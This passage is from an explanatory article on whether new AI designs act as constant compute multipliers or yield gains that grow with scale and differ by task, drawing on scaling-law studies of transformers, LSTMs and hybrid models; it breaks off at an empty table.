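# Is a new AI design a compute multiplier, or does it change which capabilities scale?

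## What does it mean to say a new design is worth ten times more compute?

A compute multiplier expresses an improvement in AI algorithms as an equivalent increase in computing power. If the old design would need ten times as much computation to match the new one, the new design is "worth ten times more compute". Forecasters of AI progress rely on these multipliers to combine the effects of better algorithms and bigger computers in one calculation. But the number can mislead, because a design might help far more in large training runs than in small ones, or help with some abilities and hardly at all with others. It might also make possible something the old design could not do at any size.

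### Training compute and scaling laws

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network repeatedly on examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Because the totals are so large, people in the field count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

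Compute is attractive to forecasters because a network's errors fall in a regular way as the network and its training data grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for transformers, the network design behind today's language models:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

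Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The exponents α and β set how fast the loss falls as N and D grow, and a and b are constants. L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so if a developer splits a budget well between model size and data, the formula gives loss as a function of compute alone. In Hoffmann's results, the loss above L₀, which is the part training can remove, is proportional to C^−0.154, where C is training compute and 0.154 is the scaling exponent. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the remaining loss above L₀.

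### One unit for hardware and algorithms

Algorithmic progress has no natural unit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, explains that researchers usually report an advance as a new record on a benchmark (a standard test), using accuracy percentages, game ratings or translation scores that can't be converted into one another. Equal gains on a single scale can also represent different amounts of progress. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy removes a little under half of the errors, while going from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all of them.

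Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed and measured how much less compute later designs needed to reach it. Their baseline was AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, which scored 79.1% on the ImageNet benchmark. They trained later designs until each one matched that score, and counted the operations. By 2019, a design called EfficientNet could match it with 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months. The figure is sensitive to the set-up. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times instead of 44.

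Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call such a figure the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They had in mind techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the recipe suits any change of method:

1. Train a model the old way with compute C, and measure its performance.
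2. Train a model with the new method on the same C, and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*.
4. The gain is C′/C.

The old method in this ratio is the reference algorithm, and the gain means nothing until someone names it.

Effective compute is E = A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency gain of today's algorithm over a fixed older one. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold. That increase is how far a developer would have had to scale up the models of 2012 to reach the abilities of 2018, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a plain-language summary of the paper, compares the adjustment to correcting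 dollars for inflation.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) brought the idea into forecasting that same year. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a transformative model, meaning one powerful enough to reshape the economy. Under the hypotheses she weighted most heavily, the median was between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. She then assumed this requirement would fall as algorithms improved, at a rate based mainly on Hernandez and Brown but adjusted towards slower progress.

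Later models kept the unit because it is convenient. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effects on the economy, chip research raises the number of operations a dollar buys, and software research raises the number of "effective" operations each real one is worth. Multiplying the two gives a single quantity that can drive the rest of the simulation. *GATE* acknowledges that this framework "reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension" and misses how improvements vary with the scale of computation.

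### The uniform multiplier

For that one dimension to lose nothing, a strong condition has to hold. Write P_old,i(C) for the performance on task i of the old design trained with compute C, and P_new,i(C) for that of the new one. A new design acts as a uniform multiplier if, for every task i and every compute budget C,

P_new,i(C) = P_old,i(m × C), with one constant m.

On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the new design shifts every task's curve left by the same distance. A system's capability profile is its performance on each task, kept separate rather than averaged. Under the condition, the new design with compute C has exactly the same profile as the old design with compute mC. The old design could therefore have produced every kind of system the new one does, given more compute.

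In a scaling law, a uniform multiplier changes the coefficient and leaves the exponent alone. Suppose the removable error under the old design is k × C^−α. Replacing C with mC gives k × m^−α × C^−α, which is a smaller error falling at the same pace. Now suppose the new design has a steeper exponent, α′, and a coefficient k′. The two designs match when k × (mC)^−α = k′ × C^−α′, and solving for m gives

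m(C) = (k/k′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1).

The multiplier m now depends on the compute budget C, so it has no single value. If the new exponent is 20% larger than the old one, each tenfold increase in C multiplies m by about 1.6.

These cases are hard to distinguish using historical data. Ho and colleagues fitted formulas to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their preferred formula holds the exponents fixed over time, but variants with different or changing exponents predicted held-out results almost as well, so the eight-month figure is weak evidence that the multiplier is constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replace the single number with a function of compute, and their experiments suggest that the gain from the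 transformer over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale.

### Three ways to fail

The multiplier m can depend on the budget C or the task i. If the old design never reaches the new design's performance, no finite m exists. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate each case for two tasks, language and control (steering a robot or a game character). Each cell gives how many times more compute the old design would need to match the new one.

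| Case | Language, 10²² FLOP | Language, 10²⁴ FLOP | Control, 10²² FLOP | Control, 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform multiplier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| m depends on the budget | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| m depends on the task | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| No finite m for control | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |

When m depends on the budget, a laboratory that measures the gain in a small run and assumes it holds in a large one will be wrong by a factor of four. The method of calculating the gain also matters. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's budget and ask how much compute the old one would need to match it. Gundlach and colleagues fix the old method's budget and ask how little compute the new one could use to match it. Both procedures give the same answer if m is the same at every budget. If m varies, they can give different answers because they measure it at different points on the curve.

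When m depends on the task, an average can be wrong for every task it covers. If m is 10 for language and 2 for control, the geometric mean is about 4.5, which is too low for language and too high for control. Real differences can be far larger. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT on examples of people following instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved instruction following as much as multiplying training compute by more than 3,900 would, but didn't help on many other language benchmarks. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to help broadly and many of the techniques they surveyed do not.

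For the last row, suppose the old design's score on control levels off at 60 points out of 100, however long it trains. At 10²² FLOP the new design scores 50, which the old one can match with ten times the compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP the new design scores 75, which the old one can't reach with any amount of compute, so there is no number to put in the cell. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the gain is undefined, or informally "infinite". A forecaster who had seen only the smaller runs would have no warning of this.

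A finite m often exists on paper, because brute-force search with unlimited computation would solve many problems that seem to need insight. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, a game-learning system from 2013, to match the later program AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. Other comparisons would give "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning", and for those they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute. In a forecast, a multiplier that would require more computing power than anyone will ever own is equivalent to no multiplier at all.

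Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 starts from AlexNet's performance, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed by reaching a level no earlier system had reached. They think such new capabilities probably account for more of AI's progress than the efficiency gains they measured, which are easier to count.

### What counts as a paradigm

People disagree most sharply about multipliers when the new design would be a new paradigm, meaning a broad way of building AI. Large language models are one example. Another is reinforcement learning from scratch, in which a system starts with no human examples and learns by trial and error. People don't agree on where one paradigm ends and another begins.

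Models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024. They use much more computation each time they run, and the length of the tasks AI could complete began to grow faster at about that time. Astral Codex Ten calls this a kink in the trend, but does not think it amounts to the upheaval that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted when he objected to Cotra's method, which was a shift that could not be counted as "algorithmic progress". Other analysts have expressed the 2024 change as an amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, with more computation needed each time the model runs.

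The term "paradigm" is more useful when it describes only how developers build a system. We can then measure whether a given new paradigm acts like extra compute. Defining a paradigm as a change too deep to express as a compute multiplier would settle that question without any measurement.

### Why the choice matters to forecasts

Looking back in 2026, Astral Codex Ten judges that improvements in the technology since 2020 really have been measurable as multiples of compute, much as Cotra assumed. Her forecast was still too late, and its largest error was the rate of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. Later estimates by Epoch AI put it at roughly 200%. The essay attributes the gap to measuring progress by the compute needed to match AlexNet. That task had become easy and left little room for further gains, while efficiency at the frontier was improving much faster, so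 the rate measured on it did not carry over to other tasks.

Forecasts of AI systems that do AI research rely on the assumption even more heavily. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that a model with only one quantity of research effort implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. More efficient computation makes it possible to run more AI researchers at the students' level, but whether it ever produces one at Radford's level depends on which tasks the system can do at all, and a single total of effective compute does not measure that.

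The multiplier also affects when abilities are forecast to arrive. Astral Codex Ten reports Epoch AI figures showing that the compute in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, a uniform multiplier of 10 brings every ability forward by about 1.8 years. If the multiplier for control is only 2, control comes forward by six or seven months, while language still comes forward by the full 1.8 years. If the old design levels off below the required skill, it will never reach control, however much compute it gets. The forecast then depends on when someone finds the new design, which can't be predicted from the compute trend.

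## Does the multiplier stay the same as training runs grow?

A multiplier measured in a small training run carries over to a large one only if added compute improves the old and new designs at the same rate. Experiments on language models suggest that most of the progress researchers had measured since 2012 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. The size of those benefits in today's biggest runs is much less certain, because the experiments stopped far below that scale.

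### Why a steeper curve has no single multiplier

The earlier formula for m(C) gave the gain at the new design's budget. Gundlach and colleagues use a gain f(C) that starts from the old design's budget C. Suppose the reducible loss (the loss above L₀) is a × C^−α for the old design and a′ × C^−α′ for the new one. The new design needs only C/f to match the old one:

a × C^−α = a′ × (C/f)^−α′

Solving for f gives

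f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′).

As with m(C), the gain is constant only if the exponents match.

In an invented example, α = 0.08 and α′ = 0.10. A tenfold increase in compute then removes about 17% of the reducible loss under the old design and 21% under the new one, a difference that is easy to overlook in a single experiment. But the exponent on C is 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2, so each 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10. A design worth 2 times the compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP is worth 20 times at 10²⁰ and 200 times at 10²⁵. The two designs tie at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP, and the old one is better below that, so a laboratory that ran only smaller experiments would reject the new design.

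For the same pair of curves, m(C) grows about 18-fold for each 100,000-fold rise in the new design's budget, compared with 10-fold when the same rise is in the old design's budget. As the gain grows from 20 to 200, the old design's budget rises 100,000-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but the new design's rises only 10,000-fold, from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²² FLOP.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use this difference to classify innovations. They call an advance compute-independent if it beats its predecessor by a similar factor at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at high compute but helps little, or even hurts, at low compute. They count the transformer as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and run only a few of them for each piece of text. Their compute-independent examples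 are smaller adjustments, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

They then trained small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse than the baseline and the larger one about equal to it. This trend fits their theory, but the compute-dependent changes didn't clearly beat the baseline at either size, and two small sizes can't show how the trend continues in larger models.

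### The 22,000-fold gain

The argument started when Ho and colleagues used their halving time of about eight months to calculate that better training algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

They were wary of the number themselves. No comparison in their data showed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. They warned that recent innovations might do little for very small models, and that their work gave no compelling reason to think anyone could train a tiny modern model to match a huge old one.

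The source of the gain was also hard to identify. When they added the transformer to their formula as a separate term, its gain was equivalent to only about 7 times the compute (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other four-fifths would then have to come from a long series of smaller improvements. The formula assumed that switching to a transformer cuts reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, so the estimated gain could grow very little, from 6.6 times at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 times at 10²⁵.

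### Testing the improvements directly

Gundlach and colleagues looked for those smaller improvements by running ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Changing where the network normalises its internal values made a difference of 87%, and changing how it encodes word order made a difference of 44%. The schedule for adjusting the learning rate during training hardly mattered.

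The gains from separate components also did not multiply when combined. Based on the separate tests, reverting four components at once should have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the increase was only 1.33. The full path from an LSTM (a network that reads text in order and carries a running memory forward) to the modern transformer should have produced a 21.7-fold compute gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T did because its other parts don't fit the old engine, so swapping parts one by one exaggerates each part's contribution.

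With generous allowances for better data, tokenisers (the programs that cut text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts models, the explained gain at this small scale was about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

They then trained families of models of different sizes on C4, a large collection of web text. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million. They also built a "retro" transformer, with the four components set back to roughly their 2017 versions. For each family, they fitted a curve to the best loss reached at each compute budget.

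| Design | Fitted scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the formula for f gives an exponent of 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute budget raises the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 1.9. That advantage was 7.9 times at a high loss and 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Two other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain on a translation benchmark, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 times from the training compute reported in the original transformer paper.

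The retro and modern transformers have nearly equal exponents, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern design's advantage as independent of scale. Taken at face value, though, the small difference in the fitted exponents would increase that advantage by about 10% for each tenfold rise in compute, or by a factor of about 1.8 over six orders of magnitude. That is small compared with the LSTM result, but it suggests the advantage may not be completely independent of scale.

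The following breakdown extends the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
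| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Measured this way, 88% of the gain comes from two changes that depend on scale. The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to better data, tokenisers, innovations they didn't test and error in the extrapolation. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same method gives a total gain of only about 20 times, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in a decade.

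### A gain that shrinks before it grows

The 3.7-fold change in the table corrects a mistake. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this choice, in which model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times bigger and use 1.9 times more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Later work traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's experiments, the way Kaplan's team counted parameters and a detail of the learning-rate schedule.

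Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain from this correction with algebra alone. They take Hoffmann's formula for loss as true, work out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and ask how little compute would reach that loss with the best split:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756)^6.51

Some values show the shape of the curve:

| Training compute | Gain from the better split |
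|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's rule makes the model too small. Near 10¹⁹ FLOP the rule is about right, so correcting it saves no compute. Beyond that, models that follow the rule are too big and are trained on too little text, and the wasted compute grows as training runs get larger.

This gain depends on scale, but the formula linking loss to model size and data, including its exponents, stays the same. Only the developer's choice within that formula changes. A single pair of exponents would make the gain rise or fall steadily, whereas this one falls and then rises. It settles into a simple power of C, about C^0.51, only at very large budgets, where the shortage of text dominates.

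The calculation assumes that developers followed one rule and then the other, but Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear which rule developers used for many historical models.

### Progress depends on what it is measured against

If gains grow with scale, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a lab trains a mixture-of-experts transformer each year, using more compute each time but changing nothing else. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm stays the same, because the transformer's benefit increases with compute. Under Gundlach and colleagues' assumption about mixture-of-experts, their advantage over ordinary "dense" transformers, which run the whole network for every piece of text, stays at a factor of 2, so its growth is zero.

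Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes this as "milking" a one-time switch. In his view, Ho and colleagues' method counts the transformer's growing benefit as new progress, even though the algorithm has stopped changing. A reader replied that the method might not make this error, because the data after 2018 include models trained at different times with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit should show no progress. But the reader conceded that time and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy.

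Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) identifies a related weakness. The rate of progress in such a fit is the improvement credited to each passing year divided by the improvement credited to extra data, so underestimating the effect of data inflates the rate. Whitfill compared Ho and colleagues' value for the effect of data with results from experiments that held the algorithm fixed. His first-pass estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine.

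The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed for image classification halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%, which was close to the best models of the time. Hernandez and Brown based their estimate on AlexNet, which puts it at the slow end of that range.

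### How firm is the extrapolation?

The biggest weakness in Gundlach and colleagues' result is that it extrapolates far beyond their experiments. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, reviewed their work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He largely accepts the argument about scale and says it means that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading. But he points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and that the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude further.

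Even the 29-fold gap seems to rely partly on extrapolation. According to the fitted curves, a transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach that loss, so an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸, several times more than the largest LSTM run used. Only the 7.9-fold gap falls clearly within the range of compute that both designs covered.

Small errors in an exponent can greatly change the estimated gain over such a large range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the curve to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The second test exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the predicted losses at scales where they had measured them. Even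 the first range spans a factor of 74. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the log gain throughout, so the claim about where progress came from is much more robust than the estimate of the total.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, put the total for 2023 at 6,930 times, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published with the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 still gives that figure. The current version of the paper gives roughly half that. Both figures are within the range of the sensitivity test, and it would be a mistake to base a forecast on either.

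The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, checked that one LSTM layer did better than two, and removed dropout, a standard technique that was making the LSTM worse. But they accept that a fuller search might find settings that narrow the gap or change its slope. Something similar happened with optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters. For years researchers thought a simple optimiser called SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until new work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

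The models saw only 128 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, which probably understates the transformer's advantage. Ho and colleagues note that this advantage may look larger on longer passages. The two biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either at a large scale.

The experiments also leave out most of what changed after 2023 and all post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Evidence from frontier models can't yet fill the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) plots a capability score against the logarithm of compute, but there were too few frontier models at sufficiently different compute budgets to tell whether progress lifts the whole line or makes it steeper.

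### Newer experiments

In the most useful independent test so far, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (September 2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues examined whether changing the architecture of modern transformers could alter the exponent. The usual view was that architectural changes shift the whole curve by a constant factor and leave the exponent unchanged.

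Their main technique is to start training with fewer layers and add more partway through, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth only later. They fitted a separate recipe for each design, so that a badly scaled setting wouldn't be mistaken for a difference between architectures. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard transformer would need 1.55 times as much compute to match the growing model. They then trained a model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. Its performance matched the predicted curve, which gives an advantage of 1.8 times at that scale. They project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP.

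This shows that an architectural change can produce a gain that grows with scale, at budgets thousands of times larger than Gundlach and colleagues used, and with a prediction checked outside the fitted range. It doesn't replicate the LSTM result, because it compares different designs. The gain also grows much more slowly. From 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP it rises by about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's lead over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase. That 12% is about the size of the difference between retro and modern transformers that Gundlach and colleagues treated as negligible.

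Chen and colleagues say that constant improvements are still more common, such as Muon, a newer optimiser that saves about 40% of compute across scales. The size of a gain also depends heavily on the baseline. In their headline result, a 7.4-billion-parameter model matches a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute, but it is only 1.8 times as efficient as a standard transformer trained by the same team. Most of the factor of 20 must come from other changes since 2020.

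Better data is an obvious candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Multiplying the two gives 44, but their joint estimate of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 over six years, so here too the separate gains overstate the combined one.

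Patel and Han's yearly rate is about half of the threefold improvement usually quoted from Ho and colleagues. One reason they give is that many innovations may help only in larger runs or on longer texts. They add that much model research mainly made huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That benefit doesn't show up as a compute saving in a small experiment. Their finding about data may not hold at large scale either. Small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can learn from almost any text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering data helped less as compute rose, until training on unfiltered data worked best.

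Mixture-of-experts models raise the opposite problem. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 times, taken from earlier literature, because these models are hard to test at small sizes. Forethought cites two studies with much higher estimates, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both find that the gain grows with compute. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the forum post announcing the paper, argued that many comparisons are unfair to mixture-of-experts models because these need more text to perform their best. The commenter estimated that with enough text the gain is 3 to 6 times, depending on how small a part of the network runs at once. Moving just the assumed factor of 2 into the scale-dependent group would raise that group's share of the log gain from 88% to about 97%.

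### How much is left for everything else?

If the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the measured progress, the remaining improvements to the core learning algorithm must be modest. Byrnes guesses they total less than a factor of 10 between 2018 and early 2026, or around 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 for the adjustments Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for tricks they didn't test.

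He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some innovations let models handle much longer texts, and he doesn't know how to express their value as a multiplier. Engineering work makes better use of particular chips, but only up to 100% of their capacity. Better data, including text written by experts or stronger models, also helps. Other changes, such as training a model to reason at length or work with images, give it new uses, and he thinks "efficiency" is the wrong word for those.

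Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to fit, so they show only that his account is possible. He says he wrote the post quickly and isn't an expert on training language models.

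One commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper set out to explain the period from 2012 to 2023, which excludes the newer techniques. The commenter also thought Byrnes gave engineering too much credit, because large training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and only 38% to 55% in later years.

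Epoch AI's review is the least definite about the cause. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability, including gains from post-training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He doubts that scale-dependent gains explain all of this fall, because models improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily. On the evidence so far, scale explains a large part of the progress in predicting text up to 2023, and a smaller but unknown part of the progress since.

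### What happens when compute stops growing

As long as compute grows at a steady rate, a forecaster may not notice the difference between a constant gain and a growing one. A gain proportional to a power of compute rises by the same percentage every year, as it would with a steady stream of new ideas. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper about whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones, uses this to simplify its model, in which changing the exponent is equivalent to multiplying one of the growth rates by some factor.

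The two accounts imply different rates of progress when compute growth slows. Forethought calculates from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress comes from one change, the switch to the transformer.

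*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the problem. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T be training compute, and suppose that capability equals T × min(A, T). Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T, and further gains require more training compute. This matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips.

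But the history may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies were buying more compute every year, so they had much more reason to look for designs that worked well in large runs than for designs that made the most of small ones. Economists call this directed technical change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers who faced a lasting limit on compute, or AI systems working under one, might find algorithms that suit that limit. Past rates of progress at fixed compute would then be too pessimistic as a forecast. Forethought adds that if each new scale of compute allows its own set of improvements, the number found at earlier scales is a poor guide to how many remain.

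Forethought also draws two conclusions for regulation. First, if most algorithmic gains need large training runs to appear, a cap on the size of runs would hold for longer than the usual estimate of threefold progress a year implies. This matters because supporters of such caps worry that better algorithms would soon make them useless. Second, proposals to let compute grow while holding back algorithmic research look harder to carry out, because scale-dependent improvements become more obvious as runs get bigger. If the world had missed the transformer, even a clumsy version of it would now beat an LSTM by enough that somebody would notice.

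## Does a new design help every ability by the same factor?

At a fixed amount of compute, a new design can greatly improve one ability while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. Researchers have found such differences between network architectures, and much larger ones with post-training methods. For some problems, theory suggests that the old design could never fully match the new one, however much compute it had.

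### Equal loss, different skills

A language model's loss is an average over every token in a test text, so a skill that matters for only a few tokens has little effect on it. Suppose 10% of tokens repeat something from earlier in the text. Model A has a loss of 2.50 on ordinary tokens and 0.50 on repeated ones, while model B has 2.48 and 0.68. Both average 2.30, although B is much worse at predicting repeated tokens.

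In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared three models of about 1 billion parameters with matched training data and budgets: a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid of the two. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network had roughly the same average loss. But on tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the other two models, so it typically gave the correct token a 10% to 18% lower probability.

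The recurrent network made up for this by beating the transformer on nouns, verbs and similar words that did not complete a repeated sequence. Li and Merrill chose those word types because a larger hybrid had done especially well on them, so the gap is probably bigger than it would be for randomly chosen words. It still shows that two designs can reach the same loss by doing well on different words.

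Loss can also be a poor predictor of downstream performance when the architecture stays the same. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller models with the same pre-training loss. Models also tended to keep improving on those tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

### Why attention and recurrence have different strengths

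The difference comes from how each design stores earlier text. A transformer uses attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones and retrieves information from the most relevant, so its memory grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM or a newer state-space model, compresses everything so far into a state of fixed size and updates it after each token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer stores 512 mebibytes and one of the paper's recurrent layers stores about 1 mebibyte.

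A small state reduces the resources a model needs to run but limits what it can copy. A state of S bits can take only 2^S different values, so it can't distinguish between all the possible strings longer than S bits. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, whereas a model with a fixed-size state can't. They also found that pretrained transformers were far better than state-space models at copying and retrieving information from their input. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) notes that a model needs recall whenever it has to retrieve something exactly from what came before, so this limit matters for short texts too.

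Recurrence has its own advantage when the order of events matters. In a shell game, someone swaps cups and the player has to say where the ball ended up. A recurrent network can update its state after every swap, but a transformer has to work out the result in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are.

Merrill and colleagues tested both skills with small four-layer networks trained on snippets of computer code. The recall task was to give one bit from a long list. The state-tracking task was to give the value of a variable after a series of swaps and assignments. A combined task was to track which position a variable pointed to and then look up the bit stored there. The table gives the accuracy of the best training run for each design at the largest size tested.

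| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
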